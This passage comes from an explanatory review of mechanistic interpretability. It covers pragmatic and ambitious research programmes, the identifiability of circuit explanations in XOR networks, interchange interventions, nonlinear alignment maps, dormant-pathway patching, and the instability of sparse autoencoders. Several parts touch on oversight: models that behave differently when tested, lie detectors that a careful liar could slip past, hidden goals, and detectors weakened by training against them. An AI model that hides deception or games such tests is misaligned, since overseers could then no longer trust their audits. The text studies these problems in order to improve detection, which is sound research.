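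Nanda also thought that people underestimated methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. Investigators can edit a model's written reasoning to include the conclusion that it isn't being tested, ask several copies the same question and look for inconsistencies, or set traps to elicit misbehaviour. The audit by Marks and colleagues partly supports this view. A commenter on Nanda's post noted that one of the audit's powerful techniques was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue, which requires no access to activations.

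The same commenter doubted that this would work as well on commercial models, because companies put far more effort into training them to sound friendly and harmless. The internals of these models might be more informative than their outputs. Another commenter expected advanced models to reason in forms that people cannot read, which would defeat any method that relies on their written reasoning.

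### Pragmatic and ambitious programmes

Nanda's Google DeepMind team put this view into practice later in 2025. In the pragmatic programme that Smith and colleagues describe, researchers start with a safety goal and choose a proxy task, which they can test on current models and which should indicate progress towards the goal. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, a suitable task is to suppress evaluation awareness in a model that already has it. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as prompting or a probe, and develop new ones only if those fail.

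The team took this approach partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. It had spent much of 2024 reducing their reconstruction error without knowing how low the error had to be for the tool to be useful. It had also expected classifiers built from interpretable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but tests showed this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders remained good at suggesting things that nobody had thought to look for. When researchers already knew what they wanted to detect, collecting suitable examples and using a simpler method usually worked better. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he was "a big convert to probes".

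Proxy tasks can also mislead. Smith and colleagues describe a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss a more careful liar. The Model Organism Lottery adds that success at finding hidden goals may depend on how researchers planted them.

Gao defends the more ambitious aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. He compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each test gives a little information, and together they may give a wrong picture. A proper debugger shows many mistaken assumptions at once. He also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones. He thinks a safeguard is more likely to keep working, or to give some warning before it fails, if people understand why it works.

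A commenter who supported Gao added that pragmatic methods may only work up to a point, because training against an internal detector can make the detector unreliable. A deeper explanation might let developers fix the cause instead.

Gao thinks ambitious interpretability work can measure its progress too. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with values predicted from its written explanation, or ablate everything outside a circuit, and see how much performance drops. But he says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures, so researchers have to use weaker ones. His nearer goal is an interpretable model comparable to GPT-1, which might reveal patterns that help researchers understand larger models.

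These programmes have different standards of success. Steering Sonnet 4.5 met the pragmatic programme's standard because it exposed a misleading test result, even though nobody could fully explain how the model recognised tests. For Gao, a circuit in a tiny model can be valuable even if it has no immediate safety use.

One commenter replying to Gao questioned whether full understanding is possible, since a large model contains far more detail than one person can hold in mind. The commenter thought that a weaker aim, being able to answer any specific question about the model given enough time, was also unattainable. To be certain of an answer, a person would have to rule out any hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would make it wrong.

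## Can reverse engineering establish what a model computes?

Researchers can test whether a method would explain an unfamiliar system by trying it on one they already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and other early computers. They used a simulation of its 3,510 transistors that could run the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record the state of every transistor and change any of them, so they did not lack data.

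In one experiment, researchers forced one transistor at a time to stay on (a form of ablation) and checked whether each game could still draw its first frame.

| Effect of the change | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game failed | 1,565 |
| One game failed | 186 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |

The 186 transistors belong to general-purpose parts, such as circuits that add numbers, and a game fails if it needs a broken part while starting up. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might mistake some of them for "Donkey Kong transistors".

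Correlations were no more reliable. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. A method that looks for regions whose past activity predicts activity elsewhere found some real connections and missed others. None of the methods recovered the description that engineering students learn, in which the chip reads an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to an arithmetic unit built from adders, which are built from logic gates.

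These methods failed to find an explanation that exists. This should make researchers more cautious about ablating one attention head at a time, but Jonas and Kording blamed the approaches rather than the task. They thought they would have learned much more from ablations if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was running, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known to expect them. Interpretability researchers have more control of this kind, since they can patch activations between prompts that differ in only one respect.

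The study also raised the question of what would count as success, since the researchers already had a simulation that predicted everything the chip would do. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), a response to the study, requires a faithful summary much shorter than the system itself, so a complete simulation would not qualify.

### Two ways to search for an explanation

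A method might also find too many explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the criteria used in mechanistic interpretability pick out a single explanation of a network's behaviour, a property they called identifiability, using a term from statistics. For example, if we can learn from data only that two numbers add up to 5, their sum is identifiable but the numbers themselves are not.

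In their framework, an explanation consists of an algorithm and a mapping from the algorithm's variables to their locations in the network. Researchers can look for either one first.

If they start with the location, they look for a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret its parts. They judge the circuit by its circuit error, the share of inputs on which its output differs from the full network's:

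$$1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}[S(x) = g(x)]$$

Here $S$ is the circuit, $g$ is the network, $X$ is the set of inputs, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. A circuit that agrees with the network on three inputs out of four has an error of 0.25.

To interpret the circuit, researchers need a mapping $\tau$ that converts activations into the values of the algorithm's variables, for example by reading any activation above 0.5 as 1. The mapping is consistent if it makes no difference whether one runs a step of the network and then converts the result, or converts first and then runs the matching step of the algorithm:

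$$\tau(\text{network step}(h)) = \text{algorithm step}(\tau(h))$$

Suppose the mapping assigns the value 1 to each of two neurons, and the algorithm's next step is AND. The mapping must then assign 1 to the next neuron as well.

If they start with the algorithm, researchers propose one and search the network for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They test a match with interchange interventions, which are activation patching done on the network and the algorithm in parallel. They run both on a base input $b$, but replace one intermediate value with the value it has on a source input $s$. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the two outputs still agree:

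$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,\,s \in X} \mathbb{1}[\text{algorithm}(b, s) = \text{network}(b, s)]$$

### A worked example

Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough for them to check every possible circuit. Their main example was XOR, which takes two inputs, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is on and that they are not both on:

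$$(A \text{ OR } B) \text{ AND NOT } (A \text{ AND } B)$$

Another is to check for each of the two cases separately:

$$(A \text{ AND NOT } B) \text{ OR } (B \text{ AND NOT } A)$$

The outputs of the two formulas always agree, but their intermediate values do not.

| $A$, $B$ | At least one | Not both | Only $A$ | Only $B$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
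| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An intervention can distinguish these formulas, which no test of the outputs could do. Suppose a network uses the first formula, with one neuron for "at least one" and another for "not both", and a researcher wrongly believes that the first neuron stands for "only $A$". She runs the network on (0, 1) and patches in that neuron's value from (0, 0). The neuron and the output both drop to 0. Under her algorithm, the output should have stayed at 1, because "only $A$" was already 0 and "only $B$" is still 1. Over all 16 pairs of inputs, her algorithm matches the network on 10, which gives an interchange intervention accuracy of 0.625, whereas the correct algorithm would score 1.

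Interventions can therefore rule out wrong explanations that fit the model's outputs perfectly. Méloux and colleagues asked whether interventions rule out every explanation but one.

### Counting the explanations

They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. For the circuit-first approach, they ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that made no errors. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, working forwards from the inputs and keeping every consistent reading. The circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations, or about 45,500 in total.

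The algorithm-first approach was tested on this network with only two candidate algorithms, yet it found 159 minimal mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1. Each algorithm had at least one such mapping, so neither the algorithm nor its location in the network was unique.

The researchers repeated the experiment with other logic gates and with hidden layers of two to five neurons. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the other approach. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. These figures leave out networks for which the search found nothing, and the researchers skipped the densest circuits because there were too many to test.

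Part of this growth is expected, because larger networks contain more possible circuits. With one output, a network with two neurons per hidden layer has 10 connections, which can be kept or removed in about a thousand combinations. With five neurons per layer, there are 40 connections and about a trillion combinations. The number of explanations grew by a factor of about 24,000, while the number of possible circuits grew by a factor of about a billion. A larger count doesn't by itself mean the criteria have become less selective.

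Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could not list all its circuits, so they isolated the final layers and found 3,209 working circuits there. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could be joined to each of these, so the full network would have at least 3,209. This shows that the problem can occur in a network that processes real images, but the part they searched was as small as the XOR network.

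### Do the explanations conflict?

A researcher may fail to find an explanation, as Jonas and Kording did. She may also find several explanations that can all be true, or several that conflict. These outcomes are easy to confuse, but only conflicting explanations would leave her with no answer to what the network computes.

Méloux and colleagues describe most of the explanations they found as incompatible. They call two explanations incompatible if they share an aim and an approach but propose different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different places. This definition is broad enough to include explanations that could all be true. For example, the claim "these neurons can compute XOR on their own" could be true of all 85 circuits. The explanations conflict only if someone claims that one of the circuits is *the* circuit the network uses, and Méloux and colleagues show that researchers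 often write this way.

The paper's appendix lists the explanations of another XOR network of the same size, which makes it possible to see how they differ. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four matched the network perfectly. Two of these were

$$\text{NOT }(A \text{ AND } B)\ \text{AND}\ (A \text{ OR } B)$$

$$\text{NOT }\big((A \text{ AND } B)\ \text{OR NOT } (A \text{ OR } B)\big)$$

These two are the same formula rewritten by a standard rule of logic, and they use the same neurons. A neuron that stands for "not both" in one stands for "both" in the other, with 0 and 1 exchanged. The remaining two are longer versions that repeat a step. All four depend on whether both inputs are on and whether at least one is, so one could reasonably say that the network has one algorithm that can be written in four ways.

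The circuit-first approach yielded 114,230 interpretations of this network, including 24 for a single circuit with five neurons. Many of the differences among the 24 arise because one of the circuit's first neurons could be read as either of two logic gates, depending on where the researchers placed the boundary between 0 and 1.

| Inputs that are on | Activation | Boundary at −0.003 | Boundary at 0.321 |
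|---|---|---|---|
| None | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| One | Between the two | 1 | 0 |
| Both | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| Resulting label | | "Not both" | "Neither" |

The neuron's activation falls as more inputs are switched on, so it effectively counts them. An explanation made of logic gates cannot express a count, so the researchers have to divide its three activation levels into two. Both labels are accurate but incomplete.

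Other interpretations differ only in situations that never arise. Under one interpretation, the final neuron outputs 1 whenever its first input is 0; under another, its second input must also be 1. The two rules disagree only when both inputs are 0, and nothing the network receives produces that combination. Researchers therefore cannot tell which rule is right from ordinary data, but they could force both inputs to 0 and look at the output.

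This weakens the argument that reverse engineering cannot establish what a model computes because many explanations fit it. Many of the explanations of this network are rewordings, partial descriptions or claims that a further experiment could test. But this is only one network, and others may contain algorithms that really conflict. Méloux and colleagues do show that passing the usual tests does not establish that an explanation is the only correct one.

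### Prediction and control without a unique explanation

Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary. If the purpose is to predict or control a model, any explanation that allows this could be good enough.

This point was central to a dispute over patching. Makelov and colleagues warned that patching a group of activations can switch on a pathway that the model does not normally use. The output then changes as the researcher expected, but her explanation of the mechanism is wrong. Wu and colleagues replied, among other arguments, that explanations found by their method still allowed people to predict and manipulate the model. The two groups were partly applying different standards.

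Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind bases its pragmatic programme on a similar idea. Nanda explained in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that the team judges its work by results on proxy tasks.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that this does not avoid the problem. Success on a proxy task is evidence about another situation only if it rules out mechanisms that would succeed on the proxy but fail in that situation. For example, a model that closed quotations by length could pass the same tests as one that copied the opening mark, then fail on an unusually long string.

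The pragmatic reply therefore works best when people use a model in conditions much like those they tested it in. Steering a model towards politer answers may not require a unique explanation. But to predict that it will behave well in a situation nobody can test in advance, researchers must at least rule out the explanations under which it would behave badly.

Joshi and colleagues also accept less than complete uniqueness. They want researchers to state which explanations their evidence cannot distinguish, and to claim only what those explanations have in common. For the appendix network, researchers would claim that it uses "both" and "at least one", without claiming any particular one of the four formulas. The uniqueness needed depends on the purpose. A classifier can work with many equivalent descriptions of the same activations, while editing a single fact may require locating an individual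 feature.

### Stricter tests

Stricter criteria could exclude some of the competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity alone would be enough, because it did not single out one explanation in their experiments and because it seems arbitrary to reject an algorithm for needing one more neuron than another.

Causal tests are more selective. In the basic setup, with one task and three neurons per hidden layer, the circuit-first approach found an average of about 107,000 interpretations per network. The algorithm-first approach, which uses interchange interventions, found about 10 mappings. The two approaches search for different things, so the ratio between these figures has no precise meaning, but a researcher could compare 10 mappings individually.

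Interchange interventions can still miss part of a computation, because they test only the neurons that an explanation mentions. In the appendix network, two neurons could each play the role of "at least one" with perfect accuracy. On input (0, 1), the network outputs 1. Patching either neuron with its value from (0, 0) must change the output to 0, because the algorithm predicts this and the match is perfect. The output therefore depends on both neurons, and an explanation that names only one is incomplete.

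Méloux and colleagues recommend a fuller version of causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, in which an explanation must account for all of the network's states and justify leaving out any component. By this standard, a researcher could reject both incomplete explanations and look for one that includes the two neurons. Méloux and colleagues also point to a framework from cognitive neuroscience in which an explanation becomes more trustworthy by passing several kinds of test.

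Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims. For example, a patching experiment usually assumes that the patch has not activated a dormant pathway. If it has, the measured effect can be real while the proposed mechanism is wrong. None of the ten well-known papers they examined had a section devoted to such assumptions. Eight supported a causal claim at least partly with a measure such as faithfulness, without separately explaining why that measure would identify the cause. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

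Joshi and colleagues found a similar problem in a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. Readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. For instance, a paper may say that a model "encodes" whatever a probe can detect, wording that suggests the model uses it. These criticisms concern what researchers conclude from their experiments, and more careful wording or an additional test could answer many of them.

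### Small networks and large ones

The XOR results may not transfer to larger models. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should explain why. A large network has more components that could substitute for one another, but it usually has to do many things with the same components. How the researchers trained their small networks also affected the number of explanations.

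Studies of language models have found several circuits for one task, but they disagree about what this means. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) concluded that their different circuits performed the same computation, while *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits were more common when a model had low confidence in its answer.

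### When two explanations are equivalent

A researcher need not choose between two explanations that mean the same thing. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, March 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

By this definition, the two rewritten XOR formulas from the appendix should count as equivalent. Any network with a neuron for "both" also has one for "not both", because the two differ only in which activations we call 1. But "at least one, and not both" is not equivalent to "only $A$, or only $B$". In the worked example, a network that implemented the first scored only 0.625 when tested for the second. The definition would therefore reduce the number of competing explanations without making all of them equivalent.

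Nobody can list every model that implements an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva developed an approximate test, which they call Congruity. It compares two models without requiring anyone to explain either of them:

1. Make a variant of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged.
2. Measure how easily a linear map can convert one model's activations into another's.
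3. Check whether each model is closer to its own variant than that variant is to the other model.
4. Repeat this $n$ times, count the comparisons in which the model was closer to its own variant, and call the total $s$.

The score is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

Each round has two comparisons, so $s$ ranges from 0 to $2n$. If the models share an interpretation, a variant should be about as close to one model as to the other, so each comparison is like a coin toss. In 10 rounds, $s$ would be about 10 and the score about 1. If 19 of the 20 comparisons favour a model's own variant, the score is 0.1.

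Sun and Toneva tested this on a task with known answers. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it and built 100 transformers for each. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and then checked it, and two looked for duplicates by counting. Models with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The test could therefore detect degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

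They also compared language models that earlier researchers had studied on the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Average scores were at least 0.73 within each of the GPT-2 and Pythia families but only 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

This is good evidence that we can measure whether models use the same algorithm, even when their outputs are nearly identical. It doesn't fully answer Méloux and colleagues, because congruity compares different models, while they are concerned with multiple explanations of a single model. Making the variants also requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, so if a model has 85 working circuits, the choice among them could affect the result.

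### Underdetermination

Philosophers of science have long discussed a similar problem, called underdetermination, in which the evidence is not enough to decide between explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a correlation between playing violent video games and playground aggression. The games might cause the aggression, or a third factor such as bullying might cause both.

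*The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, a draft of the same entry, distinguishes two kinds of underdetermination. Contrastive underdetermination means that evidence supporting one theory may support others equally well, as Méloux and colleagues found in their networks. Holist underdetermination arises because researchers always test a hypothesis together with other assumptions, so when a prediction fails, they can blame either the hypothesis or one of those assumptions. Ablation often has this problem. If removing an attention head changes nothing, the model may not use the head, or another head may have taken over its function.

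Contrastive underdetermination is more serious when further evidence would not help. Researchers can gather more evidence by running an experiment on video games and aggression, or by forcing a neuron into a state it never normally reaches. The difficult cases are theories that make the same predictions about every possible observation. Méloux and colleagues give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe motion with different quantities.

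One response is to believe only what such theories have in common. Joshi and colleagues connect this to structuralism, the view that science discovers relations rather than the ultimate nature of things. They compare it to describing the same shape in two coordinate systems. Another response is constructive empiricism, Bas van Fraassen's view that a theory only needs to get the observable facts right. A researcher who holds this view could use a "deception feature" to predict a model's behaviour without claiming that the model represents deception. This response is close to the pragmatic reply and has the same weakness when she needs predictions about conditions she has not observed.

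Other philosophers think the problem is exaggerated. In *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, Norton (2003) argued that the general thesis is little more than speculation based on an "impoverished account of induction". If he is right, two explanations can fit the same data without being equally supported by it.

Interpretability also has an advantage over most sciences. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that researchers know every weight in a network, can measure it exactly and can repeat any experiment. Researchers know exactly what the network computes at the level of individual multiplications and additions, but they lack a shorter description that people can understand.

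Ayonrinde and Jaburi think a description of what a network computes has something definite to match. In their view, a network that generalises contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, which consists of the steps it takes from input to output. They count an explanation as faithful only if its intermediate steps match the network's, as well as its outputs. This would rule out "only $A$, or only $B$" as an explanation of a network that computes "at least one, and not both", even though the two always give the same outputs.

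But they also accept that the best explanation depends on what its readers already understand and what they want to do with it. They quote another researcher's saying that a neural network can only be interpreted "at a given scale of precision". For the XOR network in the appendix, "at least one, but not both" is a correct description at a coarse scale, but at a finer scale it leaves out the neuron that counts its inputs. Predicting the network's response to an input of 0.5 would require the activations themselves, because neither label for that neuron specifies where between 0 and 1 its output would change.

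## Do the same doubts apply to the tools used on large language models?

Méloux and colleagues could test every circuit in their XOR networks, but nobody can do that in a language model. Researchers instead train a map between activations and an algorithm, search for a direction to patch, or fit a sparse autoencoder. These tools have their own adjustable parameters, so a good score may partly reflect what the tool has learned rather than what the model computes.

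### Alignment maps

An interchange intervention on a small network can replace the value of a single neuron. In a language model, the variable of interest may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map $\phi$, which rewrites the activations as a new list of the same length. They replace the entries that should hold the variable with those from the source run, then convert the list back:

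$$h_{\text{patched}} = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_b)\ \text{with some entries taken from}\ \phi(h_s)\big)$$

Here $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and source inputs. Distributed alignment search trains $\phi$ until the patched network gives the outputs the algorithm predicts. The map is usually linear, in effect a rotation of the axes. Using such a map assumes that the model stores the variable along fixed directions.

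Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They proved that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild conditions, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task. The main conditions are that different inputs never produce identical activations in any layer, and that for every layer and every possible output, some setting of that layer's activations produces that output.

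Suppose a network computes XOR from "at least one" and "not both", and a researcher wrongly believes it uses "only $A$, or only $B$". If the activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0) differ even slightly, an unrestricted map can use the difference to compute "only $A$" and write its value into an entry. After the patch, the map can convert the list into whatever activations give the output her algorithm predicts. She would get perfect interchange intervention accuracy even though the map would be doing the computation.

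Sutter and colleagues then trained flexible maps to see whether this happens in practice. In one task, a small network received two pairs of items and had to answer yes if the items were equal in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. One candidate algorithm first checks whether the items in each pair are equal. With linear maps, this algorithm matched the network's early layers much better than its third layer. With non-linear maps, it matched every layer almost perfectly, so the results no longer showed where the network made the comparison. The most complex map scored over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

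They also used the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm works out the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose the answer. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size, including the two smallest, which never learn the task.

This is strong evidence against unrestricted maps, but the linear maps that most researchers use did better. On the 410-million-parameter model, their accuracy rose over training roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end. Their accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's, so even a linear map may learn part of the task itself. A linear map can also miss a variable that the model stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible a map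 should be.

The theorem proves only that a matching map exists, not that a researcher could learn one that works on new inputs. Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the maps' training data. The maps had done well on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary test set did not reveal the problem.

### Dormant pathways

Linear methods can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how patching a single direction can have the expected effect through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, the patch is

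$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_b + (v^\top h_s - v^\top h_b)\,v$$

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. The third carries the signal from input to output.

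With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the hidden activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Patching the third unit would have produced the same output, but here the third unit has not changed. Instead, the patch transferred the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected unit to the dormant unit.

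Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, on the same task of choosing between two names. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to record which name came first. Earlier work on the circuit had found no significant role for that layer. Its output matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 channels, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations can't affect later computation. They removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions and patched again. They did the same for a direction in the residual stream.

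| What they patched | Drop in preference for the right name | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| A direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A drop of 100% means that the model no longer prefers either name on average. If the MLP layer normally passed on information about the order of the names, patching the whole layer should work at least as well as patching one direction. Instead, doing so slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after its disconnected part was removed, which suggests that the model does use this direction.

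Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They consider it normal for a model's representations to vary partly along directions that later weights ignore, and think a method should be able to find such representations. They also argue that the test rejects good explanations, because it would count the third unit in the three-unit network as an illusion even though that unit carries the signal. They split the unit's direction into a disconnected part and a remainder, and calculated that patching the remainder gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5.

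The figure of 1.8 depends on using the remainder at its shortened length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 and the third unit passes, but so does the misleading direction, because this network has a single output and the remainder is the same for both directions. The test therefore can't distinguish the third unit from the misleading direction in the toy network, whichever length we use. That weakens the toy example more than the GPT-2 results, which differed clearly between the MLP layer and the residual stream.

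The two groups also disagree about what to measure. Wu and colleagues consider flipping 4.2% of predictions a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 gets about 92% of these sentences right. They point out that if the probability of the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, its advantage over the wrong name would drop by about 50% without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that several components of a circuit usually contribute to the same signal, so three components with an effect this large could together change the prediction.

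Wu and colleagues had a stronger objection to a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. In it, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction found this way may only insert the other answer, and it probably wouldn't work on any other fact.

The two groups use different standards but agree in practice about this part of GPT-2. Both found a direction in the residual stream that flips at least 70% of predictions, and neither thinks the MLP layer normally supplies the information. Under either standard, a researcher would not have added the layer to the circuit just because a patch changed the output.

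### Different sparse autoencoders from the same data

Sparse autoencoders don't need a proposed algorithm, but their training starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the starting weights matter. They trained two autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on the same MLP layer of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

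The features come in no particular order, so the researchers used an algorithm to pair them in the way that maximised average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared the directions it reads or the directions it writes, and if the two directions in each comparison were within about 45 degrees of each other. Only 42% of features met this standard, and in Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, 30% did.

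Adding more training runs increased the share of features that had a match, but only slowly. With nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them still appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, while longer training increased the overlap. The older design, which penalises activity, was more stable than the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of features. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that over 90% of features were shared, but they used the older design and smaller dictionaries.

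Many of the unshared features still made sense. One, which had no close equivalent in the second autoencoder, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when it would be active. Such a feature could reflect something real that the other run missed, so features may be meaningful even when overlap is low, but no single dictionary is a complete list. An auditor who finds no feature for deception in one autoencoder can't conclude that the model doesn't represent deception, because training with another random seed might have produced one. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activations.

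### Random baselines

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether the usual scores show that an autoencoder has found a model's real features. They began with artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding about 20 of 3,200 random directions. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder on these activations, each with 3,200 dictionary entries to match the number of directions.

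When all the features were equally common, three designs accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the true features; one recovered only 3 of 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic test, where some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7–9%. Nearly all the features they found were common ones, but a safety audit would often be looking for rare ones.

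The researchers then turned to a real model, Gemma 2 2B, and compared ordinary autoencoders with three partly random ones:

- a frozen decoder, whose features write fixed random directions,
- a frozen encoder, whose features read fixed random directions,
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can move, but only to within about 37 degrees of a random starting point.

Their headline comparison pairs a fully trained autoencoder with one of these baselines on each of four measures.

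| Measure | Fully trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted editing of facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Neither measure tests whether the model being studied uses a feature. Reconstruction measures how well the dictionary can rebuild the activations, but a dictionary with 73,728 directions for a space of 2,304 dimensions can do much of that even if the directions are arbitrary. The second measure is how well a language model can guess, from a feature's description, which of 100 passages activate the feature. A high score means that the description fits, but a direction that the model being studied ignores could have an equally good description.

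Concept detection uses whichever feature best separates examples of, say, positive and negative reviews. Among tens of thousands of features, some will do this by chance. The editing test swaps features between inputs such as "Paris" and "Tokyo" to change the country the model gives for Paris without changing the language it says people speak there. This is a causal test, but it uses a trained filter to select which features to swap. It shows that some combination of features allows the edit, but the individual features may still mean little.

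The comparison is less damaging than it looks because the soft-frozen baseline isn't very random. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, but a direction that has moved 37 degrees can have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature, so this baseline has plenty of room to learn. The fully frozen versions are a cleaner test, and they did worse, scoring around 0.6 for reconstruction and 0.57–0.63 for editing. They stayed close to the trained autoencoder only on concept detection, where one of them matched its score of 0.70.

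Training therefore improves the dictionary, though the scores are weaker evidence about its features than they appear. Korznikov and colleagues say their paper is a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. Their results don't affect findings that researchers went on to test in the original model, as when they suppressed the "rabbit" feature and Claude's rhyme changed.

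### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Even with reliable features, a researcher has to search for the circuit that uses them. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small can form more than $10^{43}$ sets. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows mathematically that many versions of this search are intractable, even for simple multi-layer networks. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve every case of these versions in a time that stays manageable as networks grow. Many remain hard even when an approximate answer is enough, although some more modest questions are tractable.

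These worst-case results show that some networks would defeat any efficient method, but trained networks may not be among them. Training could favour structure that makes the search easier. Researchers also don't have to consider every combination of components. Automated circuit discovery in GPT-2, for example, tested connections one by one.

Finding a sparse dictionary is also intractable in the worst case, but that didn't determine how well different designs did on the artificial data used by Korznikov and colleagues. TopK recovered almost every feature when all were equally common, while three other designs failed on the same data. When the frequencies varied, TopK found fewer than half of the features.

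Hardness matters more for guarantees. A quick search may find a circuit that is sufficient for a behaviour, but showing that no smaller circuit would do, or that no alternative route exists, can require ruling out a vast number of possibilities. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. For most circuits in language models, researchers have test results but no such guarantees.

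### Can a complex system have a short explanation?

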